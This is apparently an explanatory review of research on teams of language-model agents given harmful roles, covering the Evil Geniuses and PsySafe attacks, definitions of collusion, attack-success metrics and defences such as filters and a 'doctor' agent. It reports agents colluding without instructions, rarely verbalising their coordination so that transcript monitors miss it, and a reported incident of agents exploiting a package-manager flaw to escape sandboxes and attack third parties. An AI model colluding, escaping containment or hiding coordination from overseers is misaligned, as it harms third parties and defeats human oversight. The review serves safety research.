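# How language-model agents with assigned roles come to cooperate in harmful tasks

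## What roles, teams and collusion mean for language-model agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so it can open files, run code or send messages, and use each result to choose its next step. Developers often put several agents on one job and give each a role, such as manager, programmer or reviewer. Agents that exchange messages or share an environment while they work form a multi-agent system. Since 2023, researchers have studied how such teams come to do harm together, both when someone gives the agents a harmful role and when nobody has told them to misbehave.

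*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reserves the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, but acknowledges that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear.

### How a team passes its work along

Suppose three agents have to build a small web page that shows the week's weather. All three may run on the same model. Their roles come from their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before any conversation. The manager is instructed to split the job into tasks, the programmer to write the code, and the reviewer to look for mistakes and send bad code back. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing, calls prompting the predominant method of assigning roles, and it is popular because it works without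 further training. Anyone who can edit an agent's prompt can therefore change its role.

*Evil Geniuses* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of attacks on agent teams, distinguishes two levels of role. The system-level role sets the goal of the whole group, and the agent-level role gives each member its character and job. For example, building simple, reliable weather pages is part of the company's system-level role, while being strict is part of the reviewer's agent-level role.

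Agents can then exchange messages in several patterns. In a chain, the manager's plan goes to the programmer, and the programmer's code goes to the reviewer. ChatDev, an experimental software company staffed by agents, uses a chain that runs through designing, coding, testing and documenting, and each phase consists of a sequence of small exchanges. Under a manager, every message passes through one coordinator, which assigns the work, and the programmer and the reviewer may never communicate directly. On a shared board, also called a blackboard or a message pool, every agent posts and reads messages.

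For a fully shared conversation, Tian and colleagues write the process as an update rule. Let M(t) be the conversation at step t and Iₖ(t) the message of agent k. Each agent reads M(t) plus whatever the agents before it have already written in that step, and then

M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {I₁(t), …, Iₙ(t)}.

Each agent reads what the others write as input, which allows peer influence, a change in one agent's behaviour caused by what other agents say or do. Tseng and colleagues describe a common form called conformity, in which an agent strays from the team's goal, the others criticise it, and it returns to the goal. This is useful for a team working on the weather page. But conformity can happen whether the goal is good or bad, so the same pressure could lead a reviewer to drop its objection to a bad goal.

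### Four ways into harmful teamwork

Harmful teamwork means that two or more agents contribute to the same harmful result, whether or not anyone told them to. This can happen in at least four ways.

1. Someone assigns a harmful role. The system prompt gives the company a criminal mission, or gives one member a vicious character.
2. Someone assigns a false role that looks innocent. The programmer adds a log of visitors' locations because its prompt describes the log as a debugging aid, while the operator wants to track one particular visitor.
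3. Someone offers an opportunity to collude. The task stays benign, but two of the agents get a private channel or an unfair tool, and nobody tells them to use it against the rest.
4. The agents organise themselves. They find or build the means of working together, and nobody planned for them to have it.

Real cases can combine self-organisation with assigned goals. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) discusses the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have contained them. They exploited a flaw in a package manager, the software that installs other software, to build channels between themselves, which they used to coordinate attacks on third parties. The agents organised themselves, but they also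 had goals that OpenAI had set as part of a test of their abilities.

How agents come to collude affects how well they can be detected, even if the harm is the same. Rose and colleagues trained detectors on the internal activations of agents that had been instructed to collude. The best detector for each model separated colluding from honest teams almost perfectly in a card game not used in training, but the detectors worked only partly on agents that colluded without instructions. In one environment where agents colluded without instructions, reading the transcripts would not have filled the gap, because the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Studies of agents that follow harmful instructions are therefore weaker evidence about agents that cause harm without being told to.

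### Role consistency and role fit

An attacker who wants to turn a working team needs two things from an altered role, and it is easy to run them together.

Role fit is how closely an altered role still matches the agent's original job. The team needs this match to keep working. If the reviewer becomes a ranting villain who no longer reads code, the programmer gets no comments and the project stalls without producing any harm. Tian and colleagues treat it as a basic constraint that a harmful role must keep the substance of the old one, because otherwise it breaks the interaction between the agents. Their procedure therefore tested each candidate role for suitability to the job and for harmful effect, and kept only those that passed both tests. At the agent level, it changed the personality but not the core function.

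Role consistency is how steadily an agent keeps to its role over many turns and under pressure to leave it. There are several rival explanations for why models do this at all. A consistent reviewer rejects unsafe code the tenth time the programmer pushes for it, just as it did the first time. If its prompt instead calls for unsafe code to pass, an equally consistent reviewer keeps approving the code, whatever the programmer says. A developer who makes a model steadier in its roles should therefore expect it to keep to harmful roles more steadily as well as benign ones.

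An agent can have either property without the other. An agent with a well-disguised role may drop it at the first plainly criminal request, while one playing the ranting villain may stay in character for a hundred turns.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed.

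Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. The survey reports a small experiment with two versions of GPT-3.5. One was trained on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

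Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. One example is a benchmark in which models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

Collusion is cooperation that somebody does not want. Unlike miscoordination and conflict, it occurs when agents succeed in working together. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, but warn that greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse. That seems right, because agents that get better at working together also get better at colluding.

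It is unclear whether a team that carries out a harmful mission it was given is colluding. The survey extends collusion beyond market rivals to agents with complementary interests that are "jointly misaligned". But collusion implies cooperation that someone does not want, and the operator who wrote the mission wants it. The survey also excludes risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system, and a team that merely obeys a criminal may be no different from several single systems that each do so.

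### What counts as collusion

Hammond and colleagues say that collusion has no universal definition. Definitions usually center on secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, but researchers have challenged nearly every part of that description.

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) give the sparest definition of collusion in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. As Rose and colleagues report it, they started from three ingredients: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a mutual benefit at someone else's expense. They dropped the first because the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it, and the second because artificial systems may have no intentions. They defined the third by comparing two sets of strategies, π and π′. The set π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if every colluder i gains utility, Uᵢ(π′)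 > Uᵢ(π), and every victim j loses utility, Uⱼ(π′) < Uⱼ(π). It is strongly collusive if both sets are also Nash equilibria, in which no agent could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

Rose and colleagues object that this lets intention back in. The definition needs a utility for every agent, and a language model may not have a coherent one. The objection is weaker than it sounds for pricing agents, whose profit is a number anyone can read off. It bites in the Hugging Face case, where no agent was worse off, it was unclear that any agent was better off, and the harm fell on a company outside the system. They add that agents need not stay colluders or victims from one step to the next, and that the definition leaves out communication. Their own definition says that a group of at least two agents colludes at a given time if it meets three conditions:

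1. Communication: all members have exchanged information with each other, directly, through other agents, or by observing what the others did.
2. Harmful actions: these exchanges induce every member to take an action that an outside party, such as the operator of the platform, counts as harmful.
3. Causality: without the communication, the members would not have acted that way.

The mathematical version drops the third condition, because testing it means rerunning the episode with a message removed, which someone watching a live system usually cannot do. It checks only that the members communicated at some point and that all of them took the harmful action, so two agents that discussed something unrelated and then caused harm separately would qualify.

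Rose and colleagues require communication for collusion, but they count observing another agent as communication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates explicit collusion, in which agents openly discuss their strategy, from tacit collusion, in which they converge only by watching each other's actions. Its example of tacit collusion is German petrol stations, where margins rose after owners adopted pricing software, although the programs had no channel between them. If the programs watched each other's prices, they would meet Rose and colleagues' communication requirement. The definitions give different results for two copies of one model that never observe each other and both raise prices because they are the same model. If both gain and customers lose, this is collusion under the payoff test but only coordination for Rose and colleagues.

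Intent matters most to lawyers. Firms that match each other's prices without communicating generally act within the law unless someone proves agreement or intent. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) rejects the argument that software deserves the same tolerance. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) responds to the worry that nobody can verify how AI agents reason by pointing out that nobody can verify how executives reason either, and that enforcement works by "targeting conduct, not cognition". These accounts of the law are in tension, because the first allows intent to matter and the second focuses on conduct. Either way, an engineer who wants to stop the harm has little evidence besides conduct.

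Collusion also has to leave someone worse off, and the definitions differ on who. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires secret coordination against the designer's rules that benefits the colluders and leaves others worse off. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a study of agents that run competing shops, counts an explicit deal as collusion only if it concerns what the shops sell to customers and would harm customers or excluded competitors. Under this definition, three shops that agree on a minimum price are colluding, but three shops that pool their orders to a supplier are not. In *Colosseum* (2026), Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues define the harm as damage to the system's own objective. They call the subset of agents that colludes a coalition, and measure the damage it does by regret, the gap between the best joint result available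 and the one the agents achieved.

Whether the obedient fraud team counts as collusion depends on the definition. It communicates and does harm, so Rose and colleagues would call it collusion. But if its operator designed it for fraud and its members hide nothing from him, it breaks no designer's rule. If it is also perfectly efficient, its regret is zero when measured against the objective he gave it.

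### When an attack counts as a success

Researchers who try to make a model or a team misbehave usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which it complies. Tian and colleagues use three standards for compliance. The loosest requires only that the answer not explicitly refuse, the second that it contain some of the harmful behaviour, and the strictest that it set out that behaviour in full. A rambling, useless reply that never refuses counts as a success only by the loosest standard.

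Most papers are less explicit. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight automated evaluators on the same answers from two open models. For one attack, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator and the model. A human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but 39 of the 48 successes the annotator marked were among the other 112. Raising the cutoff for success from three to five on a five-point harm scale lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

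The models were small and older, and one person did all the labelling. Still, the study's second attack, which disabled the models' ability to refuse, came out ahead by 58 to 91 percentage points with every evaluator. As a rule of thumb, the choice of judge may change the result when the gap is only a few points, but not when it is this large.

Comparing a team with a single model is harder still, because an evaluator can make different errors on different systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example of two systems that differ only in how accurately the judge scores their outputs, yet have expected success rates of 46% and 60%. The number of tries also affects the success rate, and Tian and colleagues gave an attack five steps against a single agent but ten against a team.

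## A software company of agents given a harmful mission

*Evil Geniuses*, the early study that supplied several of the definitions above, raised most of the questions that researchers studying harmful teams are still trying to answer. These include whether it matters if an attacker corrupts the whole company or one employee, whether it matters which employee, and whether seven agents are worse than one. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long superseded, so its percentages tell us little about what a team would do today. The comparisons between those percentages are more interesting, though some hold up much better than others.

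### Three companies and 72 requests

Tian and colleagues attacked three frameworks, which are ready-made programs that set up a team of agents and pass messages between them.

*CAMEL* (2023) has the smallest setup, in which two agents with different roles talk through a task. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) arranges five roles in an assembly line: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality tester. Its agents post documents and diagrams to a shared pool instead of chatting, and each agent picks out what concerns its role.

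*Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong and colleagues, 2023) describes ChatDev, a software company of agents with seven roles: chief executive, product chief, technology chief, programmer, art designer, reviewer and tester. The agents talk in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other proposing solutions. When they agree, their decision is passed to the next chat. The chief executive and the product chief first decide what kind of program to build. The chief executive and the technology chief then choose a programming language, and the technology chief instructs the programmer to write the code. The reviewer and the tester join only once there is code to look at, after the others have decided what to build.

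Tian and colleagues built their test set from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and found that many of its items repeated each other. They sorted the requests into ten categories, such as financial crime, fake news and malicious code, then filtered them and wrote some new ones. They also added two categories, attacks on machine-learning models and AI rebellion. The final set had 72 requests, so a gap of four percentage points is about three requests. They scored the answers by the three standards already described: not refusing, partly harmful and fully harmful.

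The study used two kinds of attack. To compare team sizes, it gave each framework a version of a harmful mission written by hand. To compare the effects of altering the mission and altering individual roles, it used three agents that automatically wrote, checked and tested the altered text. The study is named after these three agents, which were also a team with harmful roles.

### Corrupting the mission or corrupting an employee

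The automatic procedure could rewrite either the company's mission (a system-level attack) or a member's role (an agent-level attack). On ChatDev, the system-level attack produced fully harmful output for 31 requests (43.06%) and the agent-level attack for 20 (27.78%).

The two attacks got past refusals at similar rates (97.22% and 93.06%). A corrupt mission mostly made the team's work more thoroughly harmful once the team had agreed to do it. Tian and colleagues argue that agents in a company designed to be harmful tend to behave accordingly, and suggest that a good mission could restrain agents in the same way. A simpler explanation is that the mission reaches every agent, while an altered role reaches only the agent that holds it. Consistent with this, the mission lost its advantage when Tian and colleagues tried both kinds of text on a single model, where there were no other agents to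 share it. On the AdvBench requests, the agent-level version scored 97.50% by the loosest standard, against 88.65% for the mission.

The gap of 11 requests is about 1.9 standard errors if the two runs count as independent samples, so it is only borderline evidence of a real difference. Which agents had altered roles in the run that gave 27.78% is also unclear. None of the five roles that Tian and colleagues corrupted one at a time gave a rate above 20.83%, so that run may have involved several corrupt employees. In that case, the gap between a corrupt mission and one corrupt employee is wider than 11 requests.

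### Dominoes or a pipeline

When a single agent was corrupted, ChatDev refused far fewer requests if that agent was a chief than if it was the programmer or reviewer. The team failed to refuse 80.56% of requests with a corrupted product chief, 75.00% with a corrupted chief executive, 68.06% with a corrupted technology chief, 6.94% with a corrupted programmer and 0% with a corrupted reviewer. The rates of fully harmful output, in the same order, were 20.83%, 16.67%, 18.06%, 1.39% and 0%. When a whole stage of the work was corrupted, the team failed to refuse 90.28% of requests if it was the design stage and 73.61% if it was the coding stage, but refused every request if it was testing or documenting.

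Tian and colleagues explain this with what they call a domino effect, in which one agent gives in, its messages draw in the next, and eventually the whole team complies. They describe two ways this happens. The corrupted agent's messages gradually shift the values its peers express, and the agent also splits the harmful job into subtasks that look less harmful, so its colleagues accept parts of a job they might have refused as a whole. Senior agents draw in the most others because they direct junior ones. Tian and colleagues even claim that an agent's influence is directly proportional to its rank.

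The results don't support proportionality, since the product chief did more damage than the chief executive. The gap may be noise, because it is only four requests on refusals and three on full harm.

Tian and colleagues themselves mention a rival explanation. ChatDev is a pipeline, and a late stage cannot undo an earlier one. If honest executives refuse a request at the design stage, a corrupted reviewer has nothing to review. On this account, the zeros mean only that the project ended before the corrupted agent's turn, without any agent having to persuade another.

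In ChatDev, higher-ranked agents generally speak earlier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rank from that of order. One result favours order as the explanation: corrupting the testing stage achieved nothing, even though the tester instructs the programmer at that stage and so has some authority over the agent that writes the code.

The pipeline explains why late attacks fail, but not why the honest agents went along when the product chief was corrupt. *Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatDev broadcasts the user's task to the whole team, so the honest agents could presumably see what they were helping with. Some kind of peer influence seems to have contributed as well.

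Wang and colleagues also ran the experiment that best separates the two accounts. In one scenario, an honest user asks for harmless software, such as a body-mass calculator, but some agents have hidden instructions to add a malicious feature, such as one that sends the user's data to an outsider. They corrupted the design, coding and testing agents separately and in every combination. On ChatDev the order was almost reversed: corrupting only the testing agents worked best, and corrupting only the design agents hardly worked. On MetaGPT and on AgentVerse, a framework that recruits agents to suit each task, coding was the most dangerous single stage to corrupt.

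The two studies are easy to reconcile if an agent's influence depends mainly on its place in the pipeline. In *Evil Geniuses* the request is harmful, so the first agents to discuss it decide whether the project starts. Wang and colleagues' requests are harmless and the project always starts, so the harm has to remain in the finished code, and the last agents to work on that code matter most. Rank explains the reversal less well, because the same executives were in charge in both studies. However, the hidden instructions included guidance on how to write the code, which is more useful to a programmer or tester than to a product chief.

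Another finding by Wang and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that agents fall like dominoes. Corrupting all the agents did not work best in any of the three frameworks, and on ChatDev, corrupting the coding and testing agents together worked less well than corrupting the testing agents alone. They suggest, but did not test, that harmful material from the earlier stages builds up in the test agents' input until it triggers the model's safety training. If they are right, corrupting one agent sometimes makes the next one more likely to resist.

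Which agent an attacker needs to control depends on how the team is organised as well as on the request. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the roles alone and swapped the model underneath one agent for a copy with reduced refusals. All the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the test was 159 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. The first team was a chain in which a solver drafts an answer, a verifier looks for errors, a corrector repairs them and a decider issues the result. It gave harmful answers to 17.61% of requests with no modified agents, 42.77% with a modified solver, and only 18.87% with a modified decider. This resembles the ChatDev result, but the last agent mattered most in the second team, where three analysers work separately and a synthesiser decides the final answer. Modifying the synthesiser raised the harmful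 share from 19.50% to 52.83%, while modifying a single analyser never raised it above 27.04%. Chen and colleagues ran each configuration once and decline to rank the smaller differences, but the increases from modifying the solver and the synthesiser are large.

Rank may still affect compliance by itself. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) uses a much simpler design, in which one agent makes an unsafe request of another and the experimenters vary which has the higher status. The lower-status agents complied more often, and there was no pipeline that could explain the result. However, the requests included mild ones, such as telling a dirty joke, and any degree of compliance counted, so the experiment is quite different from a team building malware on its manager's orders.

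The pipeline probably explains the zeros in *Evil Geniuses*. The executives' high figures are due partly to their early turn and partly to their influence over the other agents.

### Why the altered role had to fit the job

Role fit is how closely an altered role matches the agent's original job, as distinct from how steadily the agent keeps to the role. *Evil Geniuses* contains the main experiment on role fit. One of the three attacking agents checked that each altered role was clear and still suited to its place in the team, and sent back those that were not. When Tian and colleagues removed this check, the attack's success rate on ChatDev fell from 93.06% to 76.39%, or 12 fewer successful requests. Against GPT-4 on its own, the rate fell from 68.06% to 61.11%, or five fewer. The larger drop on ChatDev would be expected if poorly fitting roles make attacks fail by disrupting cooperation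 between agents, because GPT-4 on its own has no other agents to cooperate with.

The result for GPT-3.5 on its own is less usable because the comparison appears to mix two test sets. Two of its four percentages cannot come from a set of 72 requests.

Roles also matter a great deal in teams with no harmful task. When Qian and colleagues deleted the roles from all of ChatDev's system prompts, the quality score of its software fell from 0.3953 to 0.2212, the largest drop from any part they removed. Programmers without a role produced bare command-line programs, and reviewers without one gave vague feedback. Wang and colleagues' attack kept the normal roles and added a secret task. They found no significant drop in how closely the software matched the user's request.

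The ablation counted any run in which the team did not refuse as a success, so it does not show how much role fit adds to fully harmful output. The role-fit check also screened for clarity, so some of the gain may come from better-written text. Of the attackers' two checks, this one had the smaller effect. Removing the other, an agent that tested whether an altered role actually produced harm, cut success on ChatDev to 47.22%.

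Without either check, the writer alone reached 40.28%, less than half of what the three attacking agents achieved together. This may be the study's clearest evidence that a team can do harm better than one agent, though it concerns the attackers rather than ChatDev. Much of their advantage came from being able to try a draft, see it fail and write another.

### Do more agents mean more harm?

Tian and colleagues conclude that harmful behaviour increases with the number of agents. This is the claim for which people are most likely to remember the study, and it is also the weakest. These are the results of the handwritten attack on the company's mission, as percentages of the 72 requests:

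| Model and framework | Agents | Did not refuse | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 88.89 | 41.67 | 15.28 |
| CAMEL, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 94.44 | 34.72 | 29.17 |
| MetaGPT, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 98.61 | 47.22 | 31.94 |
| ChatDev, GPT-3.5 | 7 | 98.61 | 51.38 | 40.28 |
| GPT-4 alone | 1 | 61.11 | 30.55 | 20.83 |
| ChatDev, GPT-4 | 7 | 87.50 | 43.06 | 38.89 |

For GPT-3.5, fully harmful output rises at every step, from 15.28% for the lone model to 40.28% for ChatDev's seven agents, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Partially harmful output falls when one agent becomes two, then rises. Fewer refusals can explain little of the increase in full harm, because a lone GPT-3.5 already rarely refused under this attack.

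The larger problem is that each team size uses a different framework. The pair converses freely, the five exchange documents, and the seven hold a series of chats that include rounds of review. ChatDev is designed to turn a vague request into a finished product, so it is unsurprising that its harmful answers are more complete. Tian and colleagues did not test different team sizes within the same framework. Running ChatDev with three agents and with seven, or CAMEL with two and with five, would have separated the effect of team size from that of the framework.

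Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the framework can change the outcome a lot even when the model stays the same. They ran all three of their frameworks on GPT-4o-mini. When a malicious user asked an honest team for software with a hidden harmful feature, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on ChatDev, 71% on AgentVerse and 45% on MetaGPT. They suspect that MetaGPT had the lowest rate because only its first agent sees the user's task. When the user was honest and the agents were corrupt, MetaGPT had the highest rate at 84%, against 71% for ChatDev and 45% for AgentVerse. Differences this large, in both directions, could easily produce or hide a trend across three team sizes.

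The teams also had ten steps, while a single model had only five. If each step were an independent try with the same chance of success, a single model that reached full harm on 15.28% of requests in five steps would reach it on 1 − (1 − 0.1528)² ≈ 28.2% in ten. CAMEL's figure was 29.17%. For GPT-4, the same calculation raises 20.83% to 37.3%, and ChatDev's figure was 38.89%.

This calculation is suggestive but far from proof. It assumes that all requests are equally hard, which overstates the effect of extra attempts, and it predicts partial harm of about 66% for GPT-3.5, well above anything the teams reached. It also leaves a gap of about 12 points for ChatDev on GPT-3.5. Still, much of the apparent effect of team size could come from the extra attempts. Tian and colleagues list these among their reasons why teams are more vulnerable, which is a fair point for an operator, since a real team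 does give an attacker more turns. But if the extra turns are the cause, the remedy would be to limit them, and using fewer agents would do little.

Experiments that hold the structure fixed give the claim little support. Chen and colleagues varied their chain from two agents to seven and their hierarchy from three to eight, with one unsound agent each time. The unsound agent always increased the share of harmful answers, by 14.47 to 32.08 percentage points, but the increase showed no clear trend with size. When all the agents were sound, the chain's harmful share also showed no clear trend, ranging from about 15% to 22%, compared with 16.98% for the single model. When every agent was unsound, the chain of four gave harmful answers to 54.72% of requests, compared with 72.96% for one unsound model working alone.

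The same study found a contrary result on a second benchmark, StrongReject. The sound model complied with 59.1% of harmful requests on its own, 81.7% in a chain and 86.7% in a hierarchy. StrongReject measures whether a system complied, whereas HarmBench measures whether the answer was harmful, so the honest teams may have refused less without doing more harm. Chen and colleagues mostly added agents to teams that had one bad agent, so their results apply less directly to a company whose whole mission is harmful.

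The roles of the extra agents probably matter more than their number. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025) compared a lone coder, a coder with a tester, and a coder with a reviewer and a tester. The team of three was the most resistant to attacks that plant malicious code, though it was less efficient at writing code and was still vulnerable to several types of attack. An honest reviewer helps protect the team, but a harmful mission removes that protection because the reviewer reads the mission too.

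### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the *Evil Geniuses* experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, Wang and colleagues ran ChatDev with 13 different models and had a malicious user ask for software with a hidden harmful feature. The attack succeeded 93% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 88% with Claude 4 Sonnet, 84% with DeepSeek-V3, 81% with OpenAI's o3, 63% with GPT-3.5 and 42% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest rate.

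They conclude that more advanced models are in most cases more vulnerable. That is true by their measure, which counts only malicious software that works. With the small Llama, the team of agents refused or produced harmless software in just under 10% of cases. In almost half of all cases it neither succeeded nor reached a safe outcome, presumably because it tried to build the harmful program and failed. The older study shows a milder version of the same effect. GPT-4 on its own refused far more often than GPT-3.5, yet it gave fully harmful answers to 15 requests, compared with 11 for GPT-3.5. A better model may refuse more often and still do more harm, because it completes the tasks it accepts.

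Evidence on teams of agents is limited more generally. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 experimental attack studies that had released code, data or other materials, and found that most of the evidence came from agents working alone.

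## Agents given harmful personalities, and why a model keeps to a role

*Evil Geniuses* changed the purpose of a company of agents, or the job of one employee. Soon afterwards, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PsySafe*, kept the agents' jobs the same but changed their morals. They wanted to know whether a planner or a coder with a vicious personality would do harm even on harmless tasks, and how often a whole team would do so together. Most of their agents ran on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. It is more useful to know when the agents kept to a bad character and when they abandoned it, because later work on the internals of models helps explain this.

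### Six moral principles turned upside down

Zhang and colleagues took six dimensions of human morality from psychology and reversed each one. The character they described had no concern for suffering, cheated, betrayed its own group, despised authority, held nothing sacred and liked to control others. Their attack text combined this description with an instruction to act on it and, for dangerous tasks, also disguised the request. They put the text in the system prompt, the user's message, or both.

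They tried this on four frameworks. *Evil Geniuses* had already attacked two of them, CAMEL and MetaGPT. The other two were AutoGen, in which a planner and an assistant take turns in a group chat, and AutoGPT. From AutoGPT they used one agent that sets goals and another that plans and acts. The teams worked on 200 harmless tasks, such as ordinary coding problems, and 659 dangerous ones. CAMEL and AutoGen ran for three rounds per task, and MetaGPT and AutoGPT for one.

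A GPT-3.5 judge marked each agent's behaviour as dangerous or safe, and the researchers turned these marks into two rates. The process danger rate is the share of tasks on which at least one agent did something dangerous. The joint danger rate is the share on which every agent did so in the same round r:

JDR(r) = (number of tasks on which all agents are dangerous in round r) / (number of tasks).

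If the planner proposes a scam and the assistant objects, the task counts towards the process rate but not the joint rate. Team size affects both rates, which makes comparisons between the frameworks unreliable. A larger team is more likely to have at least one agent act harmfully, but less likely to have all of them do so.

With the attack text in both places, at least one agent behaved dangerously on 57% to 100% of the harmless tasks, depending on the framework. Without the attack, the range was 0% to 5.6%. In the first round, all the agents behaved dangerously on 66.8% of harmless tasks in AutoGPT, 51.0% in AutoGen, 40.3% in CAMEL and 2.1% in MetaGPT. Zhang and colleagues attribute MetaGPT's low figure to the way its agents reason before each action. But they scored only the explanatory documents from MetaGPT's first three agents, and not the engineer's code.

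When agents in AutoGen were given harmful personalities, first-round joint danger was 51.0% on harmless tasks and 13.6% on dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues think this is because openly dangerous requests trigger the model's safety training and harmless ones don't. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the same attack on a smaller set of 60 harmless and 65 dangerous tasks gave 50.0% and 38.4%. In MetaGPT, joint danger was higher on the dangerous tasks.

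### Agents that describe themselves as villains

Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents a personality test. The test has twelve statements about dark traits, each scored 1, 5 or 9, so totals range from 12 to 108. Agents that had not been attacked averaged between 26 and 37. With the attack text in both places, the averages rose to between 68 and 88.

Across the four frameworks, the correlation between an agent's score and whether it behaved dangerously was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in behaviour. The scores of agents that behaved dangerously were clearly separate from those of the other agents in AutoGPT, but the two groups overlapped a good deal in CAMEL and MetaGPT.

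The correlation is also less surprising than it seems, because the text that made the agents behave callously also described them as callous. An agent could get a high score by repeating its instructions.

Comparisons between models show that the test can be very misleading. On dangerous tasks, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo averaged 99.6 on the test, yet all of them were dangerous together on only 3.1% of tasks in the first round and none after that. Agents running on InternLM-20B, an open model, scored about 102 and were jointly dangerous on at most 1.5% of tasks in any round. Vicuna-13B, another open model, scored only slightly higher at 107, but its agents were jointly dangerous on 60% to 71% of tasks. Because a model can describe itself as a villain and still decline to act like one, measuring role consistency requires looking at what the agent does as well as what it says.

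Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger open models are more dangerous because they follow the dark traits better. Their results for three sizes of Llama 2 support this on harmless tasks, where the process danger rate rose with model size from 35.0% to 63.3% to 93.3%, but on dangerous tasks the largest model had the lowest rate.

### When the agents corrected themselves

Joint danger usually fell as a conversation went on. In AutoGen it dropped from 51.0% in the first round to 41.3% in the third on harmless tasks, and from 13.6% to 7.5% on dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues call this self-reflection. They suggest that dangerous material builds up in the agents' memory until it triggers their safety training. Wang and colleagues later suggested a similar explanation for ChatDev's testing agents.

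Another possible explanation is that the attack text loses influence as the conversation grows longer. A further experiment on AutoGen, with the smaller set of tasks, helps distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers varied where they placed the text and whether they repeated it after every agent's turn. The table gives joint danger in rounds one, two and three, as percentages.

| Position of the attack text | Harmless tasks | Dangerous tasks |
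|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 16.6, 15.0, 21.6 | 4.6, 3.1, 3.1 |
| User's message | 38.3, 23.3, 15.0 | 13.1, 2.6, 2.6 |
| User's message, repeated | 68.3, 56.6, 53.3 | 6.2, 3.1, 0.0 |
| Both | 50.0, 46.6, 45.0 | 38.4, 27.7, 21.5 |
| Both, repeated | 71.6, 61.6, 73.3 | 44.6, 10.8, 3.1 |

On harmless tasks, fading seems to explain most of the decline. A single message lost more than half its effect by the third round, while a repeated message kept joint danger above 50%. The effect of a personality in the system prompt started lower but did not fade over three rounds.

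On dangerous tasks, by contrast, joint danger fell from 44.6% to 3.1% when the researchers repeated the full attack, so more reminders of the bad character made the team abandon it faster. Safety training explains this much better than fading does. Both explanations therefore appear to be right, for different kinds of task.

The pattern also depends on the model. Vicuna's agents became more dangerous over the three rounds, with joint danger rising from 60.0% to 70.8% on dangerous tasks and from 76.6% to 90.0% on harmless ones. If self-correction comes from safety training, a model with little such training would have little ability to correct itself.

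### Filters, a police agent and a doctor

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defence on the same small set. The simplest was to filter the user's input. GPT-4, used as a filter, caught 95.0% of attacks that carried a dangerous task but only 16.7% of those that carried a harmless one, and a simple trick cut these figures to 6.2% and zero. Llama Guard, a model built to detect dangerous text, caught 49.2% and 1.6% respectively. Both caught fewer attacks with harmless tasks because these filters are designed to detect dangerous requests, and an input that attaches a nasty personality to a coding problem contains none.

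They also added a police agent that criticised dangerous output. On harmless tasks, it lowered joint danger only from 50.0% to 41.6% in the first round, but from 45.0% to 15.0% in the third. At least one agent still did something dangerous on every task. One would expect these results from a critic that can respond only after harm has appeared, and such a critic would help little if the first dangerous action were irreversible.

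The most effective defence was a "doctor" agent. Each agent takes the personality test before the team starts work. The doctor rewrites the system prompt of any agent with a bad score, then retests the agent. With this defence, the process danger rate fell from 100% to 21.6% on harmless tasks and from 98.4% to 26.2% on dangerous ones.

The doctor finds the harmful instructions and edits them out. This works well when an outsider has tampered with an operator's prompts, but it offers no protection when the operator wrote the harmful prompts himself. The paper's passing score of 20 is also puzzling, because agents that nobody had attacked averaged about 30, and agents the doctor had treated still averaged more than 40.

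### Why a role holds

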